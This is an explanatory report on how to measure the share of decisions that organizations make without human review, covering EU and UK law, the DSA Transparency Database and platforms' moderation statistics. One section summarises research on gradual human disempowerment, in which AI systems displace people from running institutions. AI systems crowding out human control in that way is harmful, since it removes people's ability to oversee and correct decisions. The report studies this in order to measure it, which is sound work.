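# The share of organizational decisions made without human review: what the data show over time

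## What counts as a decision without human review

Software now makes or shapes many of the routine decisions that organizations take about people. Banks use it to grant and refuse loans, insurers to settle claims, online platforms to remove posts and employers to sort job applications. Employees review some of these decisions before they take effect, but not all. How often decisions go unreviewed, and how fast that is changing, matters to regulators, to the people affected, and to researchers who worry that humans are gradually losing their say in how institutions run. No single set of statistics covers the question. The available figures come from company reports, public databases, surveys and inspections, and few of them measure the same thing because their compilers define a decision without human review differently.

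### One loan application, three set-ups

Suppose a woman applies online for a €5,000 loan and the bank turns her down. This could have happened in at least three ways.

A bank's software might refuse an applicant without any employee knowing that she applied. It reads her form, gets a credit score from an outside agency, compares the score with a cut-off and emails the refusal a few seconds later.

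In another case, the bank's software only recommends refusing the applicant, and a clerk finds the recommendation in a queue with a couple of hundred others. The clerk clicks "confirm" and the email goes out. The bank's log records the clerk's name whether or not the clerk read the applicant's file.

In other cases, a bank clerk reads the application, calls the applicant's employer about a gap in her payslips, and decides with her credit score on the screen. This is a human decision in the sense that the clerk could have decided otherwise. But if clerks at the bank refuse nearly everyone whose score is below the cut-off, the score had largely determined the outcome before the clerk called the employer.

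The share of refusals the bank makes without human review depends on what counts as review. If a clerk's click is enough, only the refusals that software sends alone are unreviewed. A stricter definition, which requires that someone thought about the case, would add some of the refusals the clerk confirmed, but the bank can't tell from the log how many.

A *fully automated decision* can be defined as one that takes effect without any person first examining the individual case. A refusal that a bank's software scores and sends on its own meets this definition. A refusal that a clerk confirms without opening the file also strictly meets it, although the bank's records will show the decision as reviewed. If the clerk reads the file and then follows the software's score, the refusal is not fully automated, even if the score strongly influenced the decision.

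*Nominal review* means that the records show a person approving the decision, however much attention they gave it. *Effective review* means that someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome considered the case. *Rubber-stamping* means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. Records don't capture this, so researchers can measure how common it is only through experiments and close observation.

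The share of decisions that get effective human review is (1 − *s*) × *e*, where *s* is the automated share according to the bank's records and *e* is the fraction of recorded reviews that are effective. If *s* is 40% and *e* is 50%, 30% of applicants get effective review. If the bank then doubles each clerk's caseload and *e* drops to 25%, only 15% do, but the recorded automated share is still 40%.

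### Unit, numerator and denominator

The *automated share* is the number of fully automated decisions divided by the number of all decisions of the same kind in the same period. The *human-reviewed share* is one minus the automated share. Both are based on counts of individual decisions, but many sources use a different unit.

A hypothetical bank has ten decision systems. Nine handle unusual products, and staff check every output. The tenth handles ordinary consumer loans with no staff involved, and it makes 90,000 of the bank's 100,000 decisions a year. Automation therefore accounts for 90% of the bank's decisions but 10% of its systems, and in a survey that asks firms whether they use automated decisions, the bank counts as one "yes". All three figures are correct, but only the 90% measures the share of decisions made without human review. The survey is also limited as a measure of change,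 because once every bank answers "yes", its figure can't rise further, even if the automated share of their decisions goes from 20% to 90%.

The case is another unit of counting, and one case can include several decisions. A loan application, for example, can involve an identity check, a fraud check, a credit decision, an interest rate and a credit limit. If software settles four of these and a clerk sets the credit limit, 80% of the decisions are automated, but a source that counts cases will list the application as handled by a human.

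The automated share also depends, less obviously, on which decisions are in the denominator. Suppose that out of 100 applications, software approves 60 without human review and sends the other 40 to clerks, who approve 10 and refuse 30. The automated share is 60% of all decisions, about 86% of approvals and zero for refusals. A source that covers only approvals or only refusals can therefore give an accurate figure that is no use as an estimate for all decisions.

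Automated detection is one of two things commonly mistaken for a decision without human review. In automated detection, software finds the case, but a person may still decide it, as when a fraud filter flags an application and an investigator rules on it. The reverse also happens, as when a user reports a post and software removes it with no employee involved. If a platform reports that software found 95% of the posts it removed, readers still don't know whether people or software decided to remove them.

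Review on appeal does not count as human review either. If a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants and a clerk re-examines the 50 who complain, the automated share of the refusals is still 100%, because every refusal took effect before a person looked at it. Counting the appeals as review would lower the share to 95% and make it depend partly on how readily customers complain, not just on how the bank makes decisions.

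### The legal tests

Laws on automated decisions affect the data because they give firms reasons to record some things and not others. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's public-sector technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles for human review in UK data protection law. Human review determines whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a compliance task. If a person's involvement takes a decision out of the strictest rules, a firm has good reason to record a person as the reviewer.

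In the EU, the main text is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not require human review before the decision, so a bank could honour every such request after sending a refusal and still make 100% of its initial decisions automatically.

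The leading ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions, in which case Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

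The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores are produced automatically or that a credit refusal is the kind of decision the article covers. The dispute was over whether the score itself is a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that, on those facts, producing the score is itself a decision. It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the score was produced.

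For counting purposes, this moves the decision to an earlier step. When the clerk decides with a score on screen, the bank's log shows a human decision, but in law the agency that produced the score may already have made an automated one. That depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, which the log doesn't record. Adding the agency's tally to the bank's would then count the same loan twice, once as automated and once as human.

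The EU has not amended Article 22 since the ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change concerns the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the possibility of a human taking the decision should not prevent a firm from automating it. That February draft dropped the Commission's rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), in May, contains a reworded recital that appears to keep the Commission's point. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position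 on 21 October 2026, but that the European Parliament has yet to adopt one. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. The old wording applies until the two sides agree on a text.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Restrictions remain mainly for decisions that draw on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Firms may fully automate most other significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

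To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. This test is close to effective review. Under it, a refusal is still solely automated if a clerk confirms it without opening the file. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found employers misjudging whether their own use of recruitment tools met this test. It gives the example of a manager who studies the candidates that software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated. The same manager using the same tool therefore produces both kinds of decision, which is a strong argument against counting whole systems instead of individual decisions.

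The same *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A "confirm" button provides that opportunity, so the confirming clerk's refusals would be automated under one part of the Act but not under another.

The new rules may also change British figures even if firms decide in the same way as before. A lender that kept a clerk clicking "confirm" to stay outside the old Article 22 now has less reason to do so. If it drops the clerk, its recorded share of automated decisions will jump, although applicants get no less consideration than before. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, so any UK series that follows the legal definition could break on the day such a regulation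 takes effect.

### Adding groups together

Even with one definition, an overall share can mislead. Divide all decisions into groups, say by company. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be group *i*'s share of all decisions and *s<sub>i</sub>* its automated share. The overall automated share is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose that in one year a large online platform files 700 million content decisions, 10% of them automated, and all other platforms together file 300 million, 80% of them automated. The automated share of all decisions is then *S* = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. The next year, the large platform's volume doubles and nothing else changes.

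| | Year 1 decisions | Year 2 decisions | Automated share, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | 700 million | 1,400 million | 10% |
| All others | 300 million | 300 million | 80% |
| Together | 1,000 million | 1,700 million | 31%, then 22% |

The overall share falls by almost nine points, even though no platform has changed its practice and the number of automated decisions has risen from 310 million to 380 million. This is a *mix effect*, a change in an overall share that comes from which cases are counted, with no change in how any kind of case is handled.

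To separate the mix effect from real change, split the movement in *S* in two:

$$\Delta S = \sum_i \bar{w}_i \, \Delta s_i + \sum_i \bar{s}_i \, \Delta w_i$$

Here Δ is the change between the two years, and a bar marks the average of the two years' values. The first sum is the change within groups, which is the change in each group's automated share, weighted by the group's size. The second sum is the mix effect. In the example, the first sum is zero, so the mix effect accounts for the whole fall.

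The two effects can also work in opposite directions. If the large platform doubles its volume and also raises its automated share from 10% to 15%, change within groups adds 3.8 points and the mix effect subtracts 8.3. *S* then falls from 31% to about 26.5%, even though the automated share rose at one platform and fell at none.

The accuracy of the split depends on how the groups are defined. The large platform's 10% is an average over spam, harassment, counterfeit goods and other categories. If software handles most of the spam there and the amount of spam increases sharply, the platform's automated share will rise even though its methods haven't changed, and this will appear as change within groups in a split by platform. Finer groups reduce this problem, where the data allow them.

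Holding the weights at their first-year values removes the mix effect between groups, much as a price index holds its basket of goods fixed. In the original example, this keeps *S* at 31% in both years. The 22% figure correctly gives the chance that a randomly chosen decision in the second year was made without human review, but the fixed-weight 31% is the better guide to whether organizations are withdrawing people from review. Neither figure accounts for the stakes, so a deleted comment counts as much in *S* as a refused mortgage. A total across the whole economy would therefore mostly describe whichever sector makes the most small decisions.

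### Why people want the number

Human review matters in practice because people who want to contest a refusal need to know whether anybody made it. Research on the long-term risks of AI gives a larger reason. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As machines become more competitive than people at labour and decision-making, organizations face pressure to cut human involvement, and competitors displace those that resist. Each step may look sensible on its own, but Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible. They call for technical research and governance to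 address this gradual loss of human control.

Work of that kind would need a way to tell whether the erosion is happening, and the share of decisions that no person examines is an obvious but imperfect measure. The ICO does not count the people who design and configure a scoring model as involved in the decisions it produces, because they finish their work long before any particular person applies. That makes sense for protecting applicants but fits less well with the worry about disempowerment. If a bank's managers set the cut-off, watch the results and can change the rule next week, they still govern every refusal the software sends, even when the automated share is 100%. They would have much less control if software also chose the cut-off, but the automated share would still be 100%.

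## The EU database of content moderation decisions

The EU has something close to a direct count of online platforms' decisions to restrict posts and accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, requires platforms to report each such decision separately and state how far it was automated. The European Commission publishes the reports in its DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023 and received about 3.8 billion reports in the six months to September 2026.

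### How a row is made

When a platform removes a user's video, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a *statement of reasons*. The statement gives the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or platform rule that the video broke, whether software was used to find or judge the video, and the ways to contest the decision. The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account, cuts off a creator's payments or shows a post to fewer people. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send a copy to the European Commission "without undue delay", and each copy becomes one row in the database. Cloud and web-hosting firms, which store material without spreading it to the public, must send their users a statement but don't have to file copies, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

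The public copy of a statement of reasons contains less than the copy sent to the user. Platforms must remove personal data, and the public copy also omits the options for redress and the video itself. It still gives the dates when the user posted the video, when the platform acted and when it filed the statement. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU began filing on 25 September 2023, and smaller ones had to file from 17 February 2024. Platforms new to the database first practise on a separate test site, where any figures describe trial submissions rather than real decisions.

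The database records only restrictions. If software scans 1,000 posts, removes ten and leaves the rest up, the database gains ten rows, although the software made 1,000 decisions. Every percentage from the database is therefore a share of restrictions. The automated share of all moderation decisions is probably higher, since moderators can't have looked at most of the posts that stay up.

### Two fields for automation

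Each row has an *automated detection* field, marked yes or no, and an *automated decision* field, marked fully, partially or not automated. A sample row in slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, is marked "No" for detection and "partially" for decision, so the case came from a person or a complaint and software then played some part in the decision.

Platforms report much more automation in the detection field than in the decision field. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) found that software had detected 89% of the cases in their sample but had fully decided only 61%. Software had detected 72% of the cases even where platforms marked the decision as not automated.

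In the decision field, "fully automated" is clear enough if platforms use it literally, but "partially automated" is ambiguous. It could describe a moderator approving software's recommendation, software removing posts by itself while moderators check a sample the following week, or software applying one human ruling on an image to 10,000 copies. Only in the first case could a person have examined each post before the decision took effect, and even then the moderator may have clicked "approve" without examining it. Platforms appear to choose for themselves which meaning to use. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and asked the Commission for explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation.

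### Building a series

The home page of the database displays one headline percentage for the previous 180 days and does not keep earlier values, so a longer series has to come from elsewhere. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), the search tool also covers 180 days, the downloadable files of individual statements stay online for 18 months, and the dashboard, a separate set of charts, covers five years. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for the downloadable files as well, so the 18-month limit may no longer apply.

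The most practical way to work with the data is dsa-tdb, a free software package from the European Commission that comes with monthly totals going back to September 2023. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, by Maynard, describes turning these totals into a public query tool. The raw files total about four terabytes, but each monthly file is only about seven megabytes because it has one row for each combination of platform, day, category, legal ground, automation value and type of restriction, with a count of the matching statements. The Commission also offers a more detailed version that splits the counts by every field except the free text.

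Late filing can distort a series built this way, because the daily files group statements by the day of filing. In the second half of 2025, TikTok filed half of its statements more than 17 days after the decision, and X filed half of its statements more than 30 days after. A monthly chart can therefore show a surge in January for decisions that a platform made in December.

On 1 July 2025, the Commission began requiring platforms to use a common template for their transparency reports, the moderation summaries that the largest platforms must publish twice a year. It also changed the database's categories to match. The original schema had 14 main categories of violation and the present one has 17 (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*). The three values for automated decisions stayed the same, so a platform's automated share can be compared before and after the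 change. But tracking one category on a platform, such as pornography, across the change requires mapping old categories to new ones, which makes a mix effect within a platform harder to detect.

### The readings since 2023

Drolsbach and Pröllochs analyzed about 156 million statements that eight social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) submitted in the database's first two months. The platforms had marked 60.7% of these decisions as fully automated, 31.5% as partially automated and 7.7% as not automated.

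Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million statements from the same eight platforms over the first 100 days, to 2 January 2024. They reported automation by platform. TikTok marked 92% of its statements as fully automated and YouTube 28%, while Facebook, Instagram and X marked none. Weighting these shares by each platform's number of statements gives a pooled figure of about 50%.

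The pooled figure is 11 points below the one Drolsbach and Pröllochs found in largely the same data, but this gap could arise without any platform changing its practices. Drolsbach and Pröllochs left out content posted before 25 August 2023. That removed many restrictions by Pinterest and YouTube, which often act on posts that are months old, so TikTok made up 64% of their sample but only 52% of the larger one. Because TikTok automates 92% of its restrictions, its smaller share lowers the pooled figure by 11 points.

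*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers all 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops, app stores and Booking.com as well as social media. AliExpress, Google Maps, Google Shopping and TikTok marked most or all of their decisions as fully automated. X, LinkedIn and Booking.com marked none, although Trujillo and his co-authors found 21% at LinkedIn over a longer period.

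*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), by ITIF, a US think tank critical of the law, counted 57.4 million decisions on a single day, 31 July 2024. Software detected 97% of the cases and fully decided over half.

The latest figures come from the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. On 2 September 2026, it showed a fully automated share of 43% among 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms. Ten days earlier, it showed 42% among 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms.

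| Period | Whose decisions | Statements | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Sept to 25 Nov 2023 | Eight social platforms, recent content only | 156 million | 61% |
| 25 Sept 2023 to 2 Jan 2024 | The same eight, all content | 353 million | about 50% |
| 31 July 2024 | All platforms | 57.4 million | over half |
| July to Dec 2025 | The same eight social platforms | 630 million | at least 24% |
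| 180 days to 23 Aug 2026 | 365 platforms | 3.71 billion | 42% |
| 180 days to 2 Sept 2026 | 367 platforms | 3.80 billion | 43% |

The last column does not show a trend over time, because the rows cover different sets of platforms and the 24% for late 2025 is a minimum, calculated below. The two readings from 2026 also support no conclusion about change. They share 170 of their 180 days, and because the percentages are rounded, a rise from 42.4% to 42.6% would change the displayed figure from 42 to 43.

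### Google Shopping's weight in the total

Google Shopping, Google's product search, has supplied most of the database for much of its existence. It accounted for 52% of the ten-day sample that Kaushal and colleagues drew in November 2023 and for 68% of all statements filed in the first 100 days. By 1 February 2024, it had filed over 2.8 billion of nearly 3.5 billion statements, or about 80%, according to EPIC's *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024). Based on the difference between the last two counts, Google Shopping added roughly 1.8 billion statements in January 2024, while all other platforms together added about 200 million.

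Google Shopping accounts for 68% of the rows. Maynard notes that almost all of these record shop listings that Google removed as outside the scope of its service, and warns that "almost any cross-platform sum is really just measuring Google Shopping". If the share of decisions that Google Shopping labels as automated changed by ten percentage points, the overall share would change by nearly seven. The same change at LinkedIn would move the overall share by less than a thousandth of a point.

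In November 2023, Google Shopping and TikTok together filed 69% of all statements and marked most or all of them as fully automated. If "most" means nine in ten, those two platforms alone put the overall automated share above 60% that month. The drop to the home page's 43% by 2026 could equally mean that humans now review more decisions, that Google Shopping files a smaller part of the total, or that it has started to label its delistings differently. The overall share can't distinguish between these explanations, so only series for single platforms are informative. In *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Maynard likewise advises users of his query tool to select one platform before adding anything up.

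### Two years of labels, platform by platform

The best recent evidence on individual platforms comes from a 2026 study by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci. They collected all 630 million statements that the eight social platforms filed in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports for the same six months, the first to use the common template.

TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated in that period, down from 92% two years earlier. Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, up from 98%. Meta's Facebook and Instagram again marked none as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, as it always had.

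These labels hardly changed in two years, which could mean that human review on the big social platforms hardly changed, or that each platform's engineers picked a value when they first built the reporting software and nobody has updated it since. Over the same period, the number of statements per day fell from about 1.8 million to 0.9 million at TikTok, rose from 0.6 million to 0.9 million at Pinterest, and more than tripled at Instagram. It would be a little surprising if the division of work between people and software had stayed the same while volumes changed that much.

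TikTok's shrinking volume also affects the pooled figures. Its fully automated decisions fell from 48% of all statements from the eight platforms in the first 100 days to 24% in late 2025. Nearly all of that fall came from TikTok making up a smaller share of the total, since the share of its own decisions that were fully automated fell by only one percentage point.

The timing of decisions offers a partial check on the labels, because software runs all week while most office staff have weekends off. LinkedIn's statements fall sharply on Saturdays and Sundays, which fits its claim that people make most of its decisions, although its users are also less active then. In nearly all of X's statements, the restriction took effect on the day the user posted the content, yet X reported using no software to find or judge it. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. YouTube's data show a similar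 oddity in October 2023, when it filed about 730,000 statements in one day, nearly all for advertisements that it said it had disabled by hand.

### The database against the platforms' own reports

Platforms report the same decisions row by row in the database and as totals in their transparency reports. Since the July 2025 changes, both have used the same categories. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission presents this as a way to find mismatches at scale. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found many mismatches when they compared the two sources on restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These restrictions make up nearly all the statements at most of the eight platforms.

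| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
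| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The reports add up to about 794 million actions and the database to 625 million, so roughly one action in five is missing from what should be a complete list. The gaps are systematic. YouTube's rows are almost all advertisements, so any automated share calculated from them describes how YouTube checks adverts and has little bearing on how it treats people's videos. X files statements only for content it considers illegal, nearly all of it labelled as AI-generated media, and its 220,000 rows equal about 1% of the actions in its own report.

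The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports yet have never filed a fully automated decision in the database. The discrepancy dates from the start, when Meta stated in reports covering April to September 2023 that it had automatically removed 94% of violating content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci suggested that Meta may count human checks of its software's accuracy as human involvement. They disagreed with that interpretation because no person takes part in the moderation action itself. Their objection seems right, since a reviewer who samples past removals to measure the error rate did not examine them before they took effect.

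Pinterest marks 99% of its decisions as partially automated, following detection by people, but claims very high levels of solely automated moderation in its report. Images were restricted a median of 372 days after they were posted. One possible explanation is that moderators rule on a single image and software then finds old copies of it, though nothing in the data confirms this. If so, both descriptions are defensible, because a person judged the image once but software took down most of the individual pins without anyone looking at them.

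To measure such gaps, the 2026 study counts partially automated decisions as automated and uses Cohen's *h*, a standard distance between two proportions:

$$h = \left| 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2} \right|$$

The result is 0 when the proportions are equal and π, about 3.14, when one is 0% and the other 100%. Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat show small gaps. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn show very large ones, and in each case the report shows more automation. Pinterest's gap remains under the generous counting rule, presumably because Pinterest marks detection as manual. YouTube's advertisements score 1.5, even though the two counts of actions nearly match. A score of 1.5 is, for example, the gap between 53% and 100%.

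The small gap at Facebook means that its report classifies as solely automated roughly the same proportion of decisions that its database rows label as partially automated.

TikTok has moved in the other direction. In 2023 its report classed 45% of removals as automatic, while its statements in the database for a partly overlapping period put the share at 95%. By late 2025 the two figures roughly agreed. The database share had barely changed, so the report's figure must have risen. We can't tell from these two sources whether TikTok changed its moderation or only its method of counting.

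### A lower and an upper bound

Because these labels are so unreliable, it makes sense to estimate a range for the true automated share. The counts from the second half of 2025 are enough to estimate a rough range for the eight platforms combined.

The lower bound counts only the decisions that TikTok labels fully automated, taking those labels as correct. It treats every other decision on all eight platforms as examined by a person, including those marked "partially automated". YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn certainly automate some decisions, but counting theirs as zero keeps the bound low.

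The upper bound is calculated by reversing the assumption about partial automation. Here we assume that no person examined the cases Pinterest marked as partially automated, or any case at Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat or LinkedIn, before the restriction took effect. We count TikTok's remaining 9%, Pinterest's remaining 1% and all of X's cases as examined by people.

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Unreviewed, lower bound | Unreviewed, upper bound |
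|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 | 154 | 154 |
| Facebook | 184 | 0 | 184 |
| Instagram | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Pinterest | 169 | 0 | 167 |
| YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 630 | 154 (24%) | 613 (97%) |

The automated share of restrictions on Europe's largest social platforms lies between 24% and 97%. The upper figure could be too low, because some of the TikTok, Pinterest and X cases counted as human-reviewed may not have been. Both figures are also based on an incomplete database.

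The range spans 73 points mostly because it is unclear what Meta and Pinterest mean by "partially" automated. Meta's use of the term accounts for 38 of those points and Pinterest's for another 27. If Meta's transparency reports are right and its partially automated decisions are in substance automatic, the share rises from 24% to about 62%. If Pinterest's report is right too, the share rises to about 89%. Both steps are uncertain. More than three quarters of Meta's statements concern whole accounts, while its 94% and 98% figures from 2023 referred to pieces of content, and a platform might well take more care before closing an account. Still, companies have little reason to exaggerate automation to a regulator, and the upper half of the range looks much more likely than the lower.

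### How accurate the platforms say their software is

The common template also asks platforms how well their automated moderation works. Its three measures are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all the software's judgements that were correct, including its judgements that a post was fine. Precision is the share of flagged items that really broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught. These are the values that Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci took from the reports for late 2025:

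| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook's software can be right almost 100% of the time and still miss nearly half of them. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software that catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 innocent posts has a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%. It makes only 502 mistakes in a million judgements, so its accuracy is 99.95%. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here for judging whether people need to check the software's work.

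Precision is a better measure of how much the lack of human review harms users. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6%, which means that 2.4% of the content its software flags should have stayed up. At that rate, the 154 million decisions that TikTok marked as fully automated in those six months would include about 3.7 million mistaken restrictions made without prior human review. This estimate assumes that the precision figure covers the same decisions, which TikTok's report may not guarantee.

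All of these figures are the platforms' own, and they can't all measure the same thing. A recall of 0.15% would mean YouTube's software catches about one violation in 700, yet the same company reports near-perfect recall for advertisements. The Commission also wanted figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, since software tends to do worse in languages with little training material. Only Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24. X supplied seven, and several platforms reported by country instead.

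### What the database is worth

Defenders of the database note that platforms used to publish whatever totals they chose, in any format. Filing is now compulsory, each decision has its own row, and anyone can download the data. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from the first four months and call the database a turning point in platform governance despite its faults. They found that automated detection was associated with faster action, and that cases detected by people were often decided by people too, sometimes with delays of over a month. Outsiders could not have learned this from half-yearly totals. Outsiders also found the conflict between X's statements and its reports by comparing the two, and Papaevangelou and Votta think the Commission may be able to use it in its proceedings against the company.

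Data on individual decisions can also show which types of case software handles alone, which totals cannot. Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated how the odds of a fully automated decision varied with the type of case, holding the platform constant. The odds were far higher for text than for most other material, and lower for video. They were also much lower for harmful speech, pornography and violence than for content outside a platform's scope. Human review seems to last longest where a case takes judgement. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci were wary of this analysis because TikTok supplied more than 60% of the cases, so the pattern may largely reflect TikTok's practices.

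Critics mainly complain that platforms can satisfy the rules without revealing much. Kaushal and colleagues argue that the design leaves so much to each platform that filing can become a way to display compliance. ITIF found that nearly 90% of its one-day sample fell into a catch-all category for anything a platform's terms forbid. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that found platforms met the formal requirements but left out many optional details. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what records of decisions preserve, nobody could re-derive a decision from the fields in a statement. The paper doesn't describe this as a defect, since the database exists to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data.

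For measuring human review, the serious weakness is that platforms fill in the automation field themselves, with no agreed definition of "partially" and no audit. A better-designed form would fix the definition, but an outsider would still need a platform's internal logs to check whether anyone had opened a case before the decision took effect. The catch-all category ITIF objects to is a problem for studying free speech, but neither it nor the absence of the moderated content affects a platform's overall automated share.

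The Commission has begun to press the platforms on data quality. At the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, on 2 December 2026, it met with the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss inconsistencies between the database and the reports, and the platforms committed to publishing the most accurate data possible. Better labels would improve the data but make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. If Meta relabelled its decisions as fully automated and kept filing at its 2025 rate, the 43% on the home page would rise by about six percentage points, even if the number of moderators did not change.

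## Platforms' own reports on automated removals, moderators and appeals

The EU database only goes back to September 2023. Worldwide moderation figures from YouTube and Facebook start in late 2017, and TikTok has published quarterly ones since 2020. The companies choose what to count, but these longer series cover periods when the amount of human review certainly changed, so readers can check whether the published percentages changed with it.

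### What each percentage measures

Each company has a headline percentage about automation. The three look alike, but only TikTok's measures decisions.

| Series | Early value | Middle value | Latest value | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: removed videos that software flagged first | 81% (late 2017) | 95% (spring 2020) | 96.5% (report online in March 2025) | Detection |
| Meta: content it found before a user reported it | 24% (hate speech, late 2017) | 97% (hate speech, late 2020) | 92% (scam adverts, 2025) | Detection |
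| TikTok: removed videos that automation took down | 42% (spring 2022) | over 80% (summer 2024) | 97.4% (spring 2026) | Decision |

Google's log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, lists YouTube's early shares as 81% in the last quarter of 2017, 72% in the first quarter of 2018 and 88% in the second. Google later revised all three because it had included some automated copyright removals by mistake. The latest share, from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, is about 96.5%, or 9.13 million of 9.46 million removed videos.

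According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, most of what the software flags goes to trained reviewers. The software removes a video without review only when YouTube is highly certain it breaks the rules, as with spam or re-uploads of content reviewers have already judged. Reviewers check every video that a user flags before YouTube acts on it. People therefore examined at least the 3.5% of removed videos that users and organizations flagged, and up to 96.5% could have been removed without review. Spam made up only 1% of removed videos, so the share removed without review depends mostly on re-uploads and other high-certainty cases, which the report does not count separately.

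The series also leaves out most of the videos YouTube removes. In the same quarter, YouTube closed 4.8 million channels, which removed another 54.2 million videos. The report gives the reasons for those closures but not who or what detected the channels.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the *proactive rate* as the share of violating content that the company found and acted on before people reported it. The rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 24% to 97% in three years, but moderators could still have decided every one of those cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 92% for scam adverts, a different kind of content, so this figure doesn't continue the hate speech series.

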